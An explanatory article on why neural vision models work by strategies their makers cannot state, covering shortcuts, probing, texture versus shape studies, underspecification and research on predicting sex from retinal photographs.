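# Vision systems that work for reasons their makers cannot state: documented cases, audits and rules

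## What it means not to know how a vision model works

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors could not say how it did this, because they knew of no visible feature that reliably separates men's retinas from women's.

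A vision model is software that takes in an image and gives an answer about it, such as a diagnosis, a name or a steering command. Most vision models are built from neural networks. Engineers supply examples instead of writing rules for the task, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its answers are mostly right. A model can therefore be fast and accurate even though the people who built it cannot state its strategy, meaning which features of an image it relies on and how it combines them into an answer. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give the outputs they do.

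### From a picture to a score

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Each square of the grid, called a pixel, has one number for brightness, or three in a colour picture, for red, green and blue. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) uses a picture of 50 by 50 pixels, which gives a list of 2,500 numbers. One can think of that list as a point in a space with 2,500 dimensions, where the model has to find a boundary with pictures of cats on one side. Real inputs are larger. The network in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

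The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the products in many different combinations. It then applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. Without this step, the network could only compute weighted sums of the original numbers, however many layers it had. In networks designed for images, the early layers combine only neighbouring pixels, so their outputs track features such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine those outputs, and what they track is usually harder to name.

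The next-to-last layer produces the feature vector, the list of numbers into which a network turns an image before giving its answer. It has 4,096 entries in the network of Delavari and colleagues. In DenseNet-121, a common design for reading chest X-rays, it has 1,024, according to Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. The last layer does something simple with this list. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. In symbols, with entries z₁ to zₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b:

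score = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A cutoff, often 0.5, turns the score into a yes or a no. This last step would be easy to explain if the entries had known meanings, but they are unlabeled, so nobody can look at entry 312 and read off the width of a blood vessel.

The weights come from training. The network of Poplin and colleagues has 22 million of them, which started at random values, so its first answers were guesses. For each image, the computer calculated an answer, compared it with the known label and changed the weights slightly to reduce the error on that image. It used calculus to work out how steeply the error rose as each weight w rose, then replaced w with w − η × slope, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The team repeated this over about 1.8 million photographs. They held back some images and stopped training when performance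 on those no longer improved, since a network of this size can otherwise fit the quirks of its training images.

The makers of many newer models first train a large network on many images without diagnoses, then freeze its weights and train only a small final classifier for each task. The same feature vector serves many tasks, so it is likely to contain much that any one task does not need. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, examined six of these "foundation models", including RETFound, which was trained on 1.6 million retinal images.

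### Procedure, weights, strategy

The makers of a vision model know how they trained it, because they chose the images, the labels, the measure of error and the rule for changing the weights. They also have all the weights and could in principle work through the arithmetic for a single photograph by hand. But they often do not know what strategy the weights carry out. Working through the arithmetic would reproduce an answer such as "female" without revealing what in the photograph led to it.

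In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard gives the example of a classifier made of nested if-then rules, which assigns a 1 to red cylinders and blue boxes and a 0 to red boxes and blue cylinders. Anyone who reads the rules can see how it sorts the objects. If there were millions of such rules, each would still be plain, but no reader could keep track of them all. Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a model "inference-opaque", which means that experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a given output from a given input.

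Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* makes a related distinction between knowing a program's code and knowing the algorithm that the code carries out. Creel adds that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Engineers write only the first of these.

The makers also have gaps in their knowledge of the training. They know the rule for changing weights, but they usually cannot trace a particular weight back to the images that gave it its value, and the same images in a different order would have produced a different network. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues repeated the retina experiment with a Google service that chooses the network's design automatically, so these clinicians knew little even about its design.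 Fuller records would narrow both gaps but would not explain the network's strategy.

### Measuring accuracy

When nobody can state a model's strategy, people must judge the model mainly by its accuracy. Researchers usually measure this by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one sick patient and one healthy one, in which a model gives the sick patient the higher score. If a model scores three sick patients 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine such pairs. The sick patients with 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three healthy patients, and the one with 0.4 scores higher than two. The model has ordered eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking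 gives 1.0. Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for sex, so given one man's photograph and one woman's, their model ranks them correctly about 97 times in 100.

The AUC depends only on the ranking, unlike the share of right answers, which also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model in the example misses the sick patient scored 0.4 and wrongly flags the healthy one scored 0.6, so it gets four of the six patients right. With a cutoff of 0.35, it gets five right.

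Either number was measured on one set of images and may not hold for others. External validation therefore tests a model on data from a place or device that supplied none of its training data. Korot and colleagues trained their model on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It gave the right sex for 86.5% of photographs from UK Biobank participants whom they had kept out of training. It was right for 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used a different camera and whose patients had far more eye disease. Most of the drop came from eyes with damage at the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. The model was right for 69.4% of those eyes and 85.4% of the other Moorfields eyes.

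Poplin and colleagues also tested their model on 12,026 people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. None of these people were in the training set, but both organisations had supplied training photographs, so neither test was external validation in the strict sense.

A vision model's accuracy can fall in a new place for ordinary reasons, such as blurrier photographs. It can also fall because the model relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about. Sharma cites a similar, well-known definition by Geirhos and colleagues, who describe shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on standard benchmarks and fail when the data shift. Age could be a shortcut for detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and is far more common in old age. In PAPILA, one of the collections of eye photographs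 Sharma examined, the healthy people are younger than the patients. A model could do well on PAPILA by treating older-looking eyes as diseased, but it would then flag a healthy 75-year-old.

A strategy isn't necessarily a shortcut just because nobody can state it. The network that tells men's retinas from women's may rely on real anatomical differences that no one had catalogued. Some shortcuts are also easy to state, such as classifying patients as sick because they are older.

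### Encoding a fact and using it

Finding out what a model relies on is hard because its feature vector can contain facts that don't affect its answers. A model encodes a fact if someone can read the fact from its feature vector, and uses the fact if its answers depend on it.

Glocker and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain the difference between encoding a feature and using it. In a simple version, a model classifies objects as red or blue from a feature vector with two entries, one that rises with redness and one that rises with roundness. The last layer gives redness a weight of 1 and roundness a weight of 0. A new last layer with these weights swapped would separate balls from boxes perfectly, so the model encodes shape. But replacing a red ball with a red box does not change the original layer's colour score, so the model does not use shape to classify colour.

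Researchers test for encoding in a similar way. They freeze the network, remove the last layer and train a new one, called a probe, to predict something else, such as the patient's sex. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports this test on models that detect disease in chest X-rays, eye photographs and skin images. The models' feature vectors contained significant information about age, race and sex. Glocker and colleagues argue that such a result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information. The last layer can use only the information in the feature vector, but may ignore some of it. They compare the probe to a medical test that catches every true case but raises an unknown number of false alarms. Even a very accurate probe does not prove that the model uses what the probe detects, since in the example with the shapes the probe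 is perfect although shape is irrelevant.

Sometimes the two facts are too entangled to separate. If nearly every red object in the training data is round, the network may learn features that mix colour and shape, and then it makes little sense to ask which of the two it used. Medical data often have this problem, because age, sex and disease go together. Researchers have also paid too little attention to whether models use what they encode. The earlier audits of medical models that Sharma reviews measured what the models encode, or how their performance varies between groups of patients, but did not test whether a diagnosis depends on the patient's age or sex.

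### What would count as an explanation

Someone who claims to have found a model's strategy should first be able to name features that people can measure, such as the width of a vessel or the angle at which it leaves the optic nerve. A heat map marks the image regions that, by some calculation, most influenced the answer, but it does not identify such features on its own. Delavari and colleagues say that their own heat maps point to regions of the retina but do not establish which features or lesions in those regions the model uses.

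Changes in the named features should also predict changes in the model's answer. If a model is said to rely on vessel angle, then altering only that angle in a photograph should move the score in the direction the claim implies and by roughly the right amount. This test catches features that the model encodes but does not use. Philosophers of science expect something similar of explanations in general. Sullivan (2022) discusses machine-learning models in terms of "w-questions", questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and remarks that deep networks seem to address few of them.

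Finally, the features should account for most of the model's accuracy, though there is no natural threshold for "most". One way to check is to build a simple model from the measured features alone and compare the two models' accuracy on the same images. Korot and colleagues cite an attempt by Yamashita and colleagues to predict sex from features that people had picked out, including the angles of the retinal vessels and the path of the arteries. It reached an AUC of 0.78, which means that, given one image from a man and one from a woman, the model ranks them in the wrong order 22 times in 100. The network of Poplin and colleagues does so 3 times in 100. The comparison is rough, because the smaller study had only 111 images and they came from different people than those in the Poplin study, but the gap suggests that much of the network's accuracy comes from other features.

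Matching a model's accuracy is not enough to show that an explanation is right, because two different strategies can rank patients equally well. An explanation can also correctly predict how the model's output changes when a vessel angle changes, yet cover only a small part of what the model does. Such partial explanations are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for complete ones. People disagree about whether a system needs this kind of explanation before anyone relies on it, but the tests of an explanation apply either way.

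### Research models and systems in use

Running these tests requires access to the weights and the images, and the freedom to edit and retrain. Researchers who build a model to study it have all of this. They can also choose tasks for their research value, even if the resulting model would make a poor product. Korot and colleagues state that predicting sex from the retina has no inherent clinical utility; a clinic can ask the patient. The task is useful for research because the right answer is nearly always on record and, as Delavari and colleagues report, ophthalmologists do no better than chance at it. A model that succeeds must be relying on something the experts were not.

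An outside auditor of a product may see only its scores. Sharma therefore includes a check that needs only those scores and the patients' ages and diagnoses. The auditor checks whether the score still rises with age among people without the disease. If it does, a real link between age and the disease cannot be the reason, because none of these people has the disease. This is a useful clue to the model's strategy, but it falls well short of a full account.

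Much of the best evidence about unstated strategies comes from research models. It shows what a network can extract from an image, but determining whether a particular mammogram reader or driving system does anything similar requires evidence about that system.

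## How training produces strategies nobody can state

Training changes a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its error, whether or not a person could see or name the feature behind the improvement. A cat's ears are obvious to people, but training will equally favour a faint regularity in the pixels if it predicts the label "cat" just as well. For the same reason, a diagnostic model may come to rely on traces of a particular hospital or scanner.

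*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a useful feature mathematically. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature in the image x, scaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The feature is "ρ-useful", for some ρ above zero, if the average of y·f(x) over all images is at least ρ. Standard training draws on any useful feature that the network can compute, regardless of the feature's other properties. Makers who want the network to prefer visible features have to build that preference into the training.

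Between 2018 and 2022, researchers ran experiments on which strategies networks learn given this freedom. Those networks are now old, and later work has revised some of the conclusions.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Researchers already knew that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network mislabel an image. Many saw these altered images, called adversarial examples, as signs of a defect in the networks. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the changes worked by altering patterns that really do predict the label.

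To check, they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, cats and ships. For each training photograph they picked a class at random, adjusted the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network gave that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the tiny changes had been meaningless noise, the new network would have been right about 10% of the time, by guessing. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs.

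In another version, every dog received the same wrong label, every cat received another, and so on. Visible features were now misleading, since a network that relied on the outlines of dogs would get the dogs in the test wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. This result is easier to interpret than the one with random labels, where the pixel changes can leak a small amount of visible information about the new class.

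*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the conclusion and questions whether such patterns are real, useful features, given that Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them from networks trained on labelled images. But even if the patterns are of little use for other kinds of training, the experiment shows that networks trained on labels, as most medical image models are, can use them to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also argued that as long as a model relies on patterns like these, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

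### Texture and small patches

Some features that networks use are visible to people but are not the ones people would choose. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a network that cannot recognise whole shapes. BagNet divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into small overlapping patches, calculates how strongly each patch alone points to each class, and averages the results, so the positions of the patches make no difference. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, BagNet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 87.6% of the photographs. ResNet-50, a standard network without this restriction, reaches about 93%.

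Because BagNet adds up the evidence from each image patch, Brendel and Bethge could look up which patches counted most. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. For book jackets, they showed lettering, so the network also mistook T-shirts with text for books.

Ordinary networks behaved somewhat like BagNet. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs to destroy the overall shapes but keep the local patterns, the accuracy of VGG-16, a popular network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. People found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. Deeper networks depended more on relations between distant parts of the image. Brendel and Bethge concluded that the networks of the time relied on many weak, local regularities.

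Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks identify objects by shape or by texture. They generated 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, so the original preference for texture came largely from the training images rather than the network's design.

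Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found problems with the test behind the claim that networks recognise objects by texture and people by shape. Many researchers had treated that claim as settled for several years. In the test images, texture taken from another image covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage in networks that pool evidence from the whole image. The texture also carried colour and bits of outline. The people tested had answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

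Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away the texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles, it kept 83%, but with a 6-by-6 grid it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The tiles were about 75 pixels wide in the first grid and 37 in the second, so the network probably relied on parts of objects that fit within the larger tiles but not the smaller ones. Shuffling also creates false edges, which may account for some of the drop. The same network design, trained with a modern recipe, kept 62% with the finer grid. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

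### Equally accurate models that work differently

The training images alone do not determine which strategy a network learns. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

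The team then tested the copies on damaged photographs. Average accuracy on heavily pixelated ones was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times the spread on ordinary photographs. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the damaged ones. Any two copies gave different answers for about 16% of the ordinary photographs, although their overall scores were nearly the same.

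D'Amour and colleagues call a training process "underspecified" if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. They found this problem in ten models for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random start of their last stage of training. The models' AUC varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of the models were similarly well calibrated for every familiar camera, but their calibration clearly differed for the new one. The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

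These tests show differences in behaviour but do not identify the features responsible. They still matter to anyone trying to explain a product, because an explanation of one version may not fit the next, even if the maker trains both versions on the same images and their headline accuracy is the same.

### Rising accuracy and human strategies

Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, tested 84 networks to see whether more accurate ones rely more on the features that people rely on. They mapped the parts of photographs that people consider important using records from an online game, in which a player gradually reveals the most telling parts of a photograph to a partner who has to name the object. For each network, they made a heat map by calculating how strongly each pixel affected the answer. They then measured how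 well the two maps agreed, on a scale where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people.

The best match was 38%, for the network DenseNet121. Among networks more accurate than that one, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached only 22% agreement, no better than a BagNet that was 63% accurate. People had picked out the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks depended more on the surroundings.

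Fel and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which their data cannot separate. The newest networks may have become better than people at the task, or they may have improved partly by exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. The measure is also rough, since it depends on one kind of heat map, and only half of the networks matched the human maps better than a fixed map that mostly marks the centre of the picture did. But the team found a similar trend when they compared people and networks on photographs showing only some of the important parts.

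The drift can be avoided without losing accuracy. The team retrained four networks with an added penalty for heat maps that differed from the human ones. In one, a vision transformer (a newer design that lets distant parts of an image interact early), agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy also rose. So makers can push a network towards features that people recognise, if they have records of what people look at.

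### Shape recognition in newer models

The best recent models are much better at recognising whole shapes. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that show, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The tiles are the same, so only their arrangement distinguishes the two animals. A model scores a point only if it names both correctly, which it would do less than 2% of the time if it guessed.

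The best of 86 models, which had learned either from unlabeled images or from images paired with text, came close to human scores. A vision transformer trained on class labels scored 23.61% on the tiles, while one of similar size trained on images with text scored 77.78%, although their accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same (76.35% and 74.96%). Training on repainted photographs had made networks prefer shape in the earlier experiments, but it hardly raised the score here, so a network can evidently stop relying on texture without becoming good at whole shapes.

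Doshi and colleagues also restricted how information moved inside one of the better models. Its score collapsed when each part of the image could exchange information only with its close neighbours, but barely changed when they blocked the neighbours and left the distant connections open. This is evidence that the model uses the overall arrangement rather than merely encoding it.

Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether networks recognise shape as well as people do. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories, as the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz reported in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Every network did worse than people when shown only a black silhouette, and none fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures. Silhouettes test only part of shape recognition.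 *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours and shading also convey shape, but it still describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views, along with information about the viewer's own movement, match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape.

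The claim that vision models in general recognise only textures is therefore out of date. But a model that matches people on one test of shape may do worse than them on another.

### How invisible cues add up

Brendel and Bethge's idea of many weak regularities helps explain how a model can be accurate when no single feature of an image reveals the answer. Suppose a model has to tell two groups of images apart, and each image contains 10,000 independent cues. Within each group, every cue is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0.02 higher in one group than in the other.

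On its own, such a cue is nearly useless for telling the two groups apart. For one random member of each group, the higher group's value minus the lower group's has an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that this difference is positive, which is the AUC, is Φ(0.02/√2) = 0.506, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. A researcher who measured only this cue would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the group averages at the usual 5% significance level.

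If the model adds up all the cues, the differences between the groups accumulate to 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The random variation partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of cues, to 100. The groups are then 200/100 = 2.0 standard deviations apart, and the AUC is Φ(2.0/√2), or about 0.92.

| Cues in the sum | Separation (standard deviations) | AUC |
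|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.506 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 1,111 (one ninth) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.92 |

If the cues are spread evenly over the image, covering all but one square of a 3-by-3 grid leaves the model with one ninth of them, which can still be enough to do clearly better than guessing. Models that identify race from X-rays seem to use cues that are similarly spread out.

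The model must also learn which group each cue indicates. With 1,000 training images per group, the chance error in each measured difference is about 0.045, more than twice the real difference, so about a third of the cues would seem to indicate the wrong group. With a million images per group, the error shrinks to 0.0014. This is one reason a network trained on a huge collection can find a signal that no doctor has noticed over a career.

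This calculation depends heavily on the cues being independent. If every pair of cues had a correlation of just 0.01 within each group, their shared variation would not cancel, and all 10,000 would give an AUC of only 0.56, about the same as 100 independent cues. Features of real images overlap a good deal, so a real model probably relies on a mixture of stronger and weaker cues.

### No short description, or none found yet

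Imagine another model that also has an AUC of 0.92 but relies on a single cue with a separation of 2.0, perhaps the angle of a particular blood vessel, which nobody has thought to measure. Nobody can state either model's strategy today, but the second model's is only undiscovered. Once someone finds the cue, they can describe it in one sentence, and a doctor can check it with a ruler.

Further research into the 10,000 cues might only make the list longer. The best 100 would give an AUC of 0.56, and reaching 0.90 would take more than 8,000. Someone could know every cue and its weight and still be unable to give a colleague a brief, roughly complete explanation.

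A strategy that uses many cues can still have a short description. If the cues were the brightness of 10,000 pixels, all slightly higher in one group, then "the image is a little brighter" would describe them all. The description is long only if the cues are of many different kinds and no simple rule determines which ones matter and in which direction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats structure as compressibility, meaning that a system has structure if one can write down the process behind its behaviour in fewer bits than the behaviour itself. A network that does well on new images must have captured some structure in this sense. Its millions of weights are a very short description compared with a list of its answers to every possible photograph, but they are still too many for a person to comprehend.

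Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand those lines well, and for now they may understand such a network best through how it learns. But the code does not contain the strategy the network learns, and reproducing the trained network also requires the training images, which are far from compact.

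*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) argues more hopefully that because only certain sets of weights perform well, those sets may share essential properties that would allow a shorter description. Better concepts could also shorten an account that looks hopelessly long when written in terms of pixels. Some researchers look for such concepts among the features inside networks.

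Experiments can help show whether a model relies on one cue or many. If it relies on one vessel, covering that vessel should ruin its accuracy, and covering anything else should do little. If it relies on 10,000 scattered cues, covering any random half of them should lower the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.84. Even then, a single cause might explain all the scattered cues, as in the example of the brighter image. Mathematicians have also proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every object. A long search that fails to find a short description is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

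## Telling sex from photographs of the retina

Poplin and colleagues at Google wanted to estimate people's risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina, so they trained networks to predict known risk factors such as age, smoking, blood pressure and sex. Some success was plausible in advance, because high blood pressure can leave visible traces in the eye. But nobody had expected a network to predict sex with an AUC of 0.97, and eye doctors began to ask what it had found.

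### What the heat maps marked

The Google team used heat maps to look for an answer. They trained more networks, of a type that gives each region of a photograph a weight, and overlaid these weights on the image. Three ophthalmologists then recorded which parts of the eye each map highlighted, without knowing what the maps were for. Of 100 maps for sex, 78 highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71 highlighted blood vessels. Half of the maps also highlighted areas with no specific feature.

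These maps marked locations in the image but didn't identify which features there mattered. The main vessels of the retina all pass through the optic disc, so a mark there could refer to the disc's size, colour or edge sharpness, or to the directions in which the vessels leave it. The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks that the team had built only for this purpose. The AUC of 0.97 came from an average of ten larger networks, which may have relied on different information.

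### Doubts and repetitions

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated Google's result, and that the company had neither shared the network nor described it in detail. Colleagues had suggested explanations ranging from the distance between the optic disc and the fovea to, half in jest, traces of mascara. If the network had relied on mascara, its result would not have been evidence that male and female eyes differ.

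Dieck and colleagues' own network, trained on photographs from UK Biobank, gave the right sex for 82.9% of them. This figure is not directly comparable with Google's 0.97, which is an AUC, though several later papers wrongly quote it as 97% accuracy. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 means that the best cutoff gets about 91% of photographs right, and an accuracy of 82.9% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91. Dieck and colleagues, who had fewer photographs than Google, regarded their result as a replication.

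Other teams came closer to the original figure. Korot and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank photographs, and a second model trained to the same specifications did equally well, although accuracy was lower at Moorfields. *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction* (Kim, Noh and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on about 217,000 photographs from a Korean hospital. The network's AUC was above 0.96 for healthy people, for smokers, and for people with high blood pressure or diabetes. In Singapore, *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.94 per person and 0.87 per photograph.

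A systematic review, *Deep Learning Algorithms for Screening and Diagnosis of Systemic Diseases*, gives a range of 0.85 to 0.97 for such models. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* cites a model by Munk and colleagues that did worse, with an AUC of 0.80. There is now little doubt that retinal photographs contain information about sex. But each team trained its own network, so their results are not direct evidence of what the original network relied on.

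### Narrowing down the region

Several of these teams also tried to find out which parts of the retina matter. Dieck and colleagues moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed at every position. In 120 photographs, covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of cases, and covering the centre of the macula (the region around the fovea) had a strong effect in about half.

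Betzler and colleagues tested their model on 649 photographs of the outer retina without the disc, and the AUC fell to 0.69. They concluded that the disc is the main structure such models use. But these photographs probably also show less of the large vessels near the disc, and 0.69 is still well above chance, so the disc cannot be the only source of information.

Kim and colleagues, the Korean team, used software to erase the vessels from every photograph and fill the gaps from the surroundings. They then trained a new network on the altered images, and the AUC dropped, according to Betzler and colleagues. The experiment shows that vessels carry information a model could use. It does not show how much the first network used them, because the team trained a new one.

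Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets*, used BagNet, the network that adds up evidence from small patches and ignores their positions. It did about as well as Inception-v3, the design Google had used, so a model can perform at this level without comparing distant parts of the retina. Patches from the optic disc mostly counted as evidence for "male" and patches from the macula as evidence for "female". The team could not say which features of the patches made the difference.

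Korot and colleagues also tested their model on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as ungradable, and it identified the person's sex correctly in 77.0% of them. The researchers suggest that it picks up subtle variations in brightness that people cannot see. Coarser cues could explain the result equally well. The specialists rejected any photograph too blurred to rule out damage the size of a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a vessel), but such a photograph may still show the disc and the main vessels.

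### Measuring features by hand

Dieck and colleagues were answering a 2020 paper by Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. Yamashita's team started from features that eye doctors already knew how to measure. They photographed 112 healthy volunteers with an average age of 26 and measured the shape of the disc, the angles and paths of the main vessels, and the amounts of red, green and blue in eight circles around the disc.

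Women's discs were more oval, and the area around them was greener and bluer. Men's retinas looked redder. The team attributes this to the choroid, the layer behind the retina, which is thinner in men and so lets its large vessels show through more. The upper artery on the temple side ran closer to the fovea in women. Its angle differed by about 6 degrees between the sexes but varied by 11 or 12 degrees within each sex, so it is a weak guide by itself. A weighted sum of seven measurements gave the AUC of 0.78 mentioned earlier. The team says it did not try to trace how the AI reaches its answers, so these are only differences that a network could use.

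Dieck and colleagues tested some possible explanations on their network directly. One was that women's retinas might have a mosaic pattern, because each cell in a woman's body switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no mosaic. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female, so it evidently does not need the mosaic. This is stronger evidence about the network than a difference between men's and women's eyes would be, because it comes from the network's classifications.

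They also marked the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these structures did not distinguish the sexes. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and noticed the angles between vessels near the disc, which correlate with sex. Yamashita and colleagues had already identified vessel angles from anatomy, and the agreement between the two approaches makes a real sex difference more likely.

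The two teams disagreed about colour. Dieck and colleagues found no colour difference, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. The Korean team also removed each photograph's overall colour and contrast, and their network still did very well. Overall colour is therefore not essential, but this step leaves colour differences between parts of the retina.

In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues followed 109 Japanese schoolchildren, taking 54 measurements of each child's retina every year. The AUC for telling boys from girls was 0.56 at an average age of 8.5 and 0.46 a year later, which is no better than guessing. It then rose to 0.66 and, at 11.5, to 0.73. The team suspects puberty is the cause. Even at 11.5, only five of the measurements, taken individually, differed significantly between boys and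 girls, and the researchers argue that networks do well by combining many small differences. The result is consistent with that explanation, but in a group of 109 children a moderately strong cue can also fail to reach significance.

### Four phases, from pictures to tested hypotheses

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, objected that the work on young volunteers tried some 40 measurements on a single set of eyes, which will turn up a few differences by chance. They also noted that a network need not use features doctors thought of. Their own four-phase method takes its ideas from a network and then tests them on eyes the network has never seen.

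In the first phase, the researchers trained a network on 3,306 photographs. They used only healthy eyes, so that the network could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex, and mirrored every photograph of a right eye to look like a left one. On photographs kept out of training, the AUC was 0.66 for one source of images and 0.73 for the other. A second network, trained on shuffled labels, did no better than guessing.

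In the second phase, the team made heat maps, which marked the disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. The team also had a program adjust the pixels of photographs to push the network's answer towards "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels and a sharper edge to the disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions. From these pictures the team wrote down 14 hypotheses about features that software could measure, for example that men's vessels have more branches.

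In the third phase, they measured all 14 on 100 new photographs. The paper reports nine significant differences in the predicted direction, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Its table of results shows a tenth, the area that vessels cover in the macula, which the team did not retest. In the fourth phase, they measured the nine again on another 400 photographs and corrected for the number of tests, and five remained significant.

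The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations. The last column shows the retest difference as an AUC, calculated with the formula used earlier for the weak cues.

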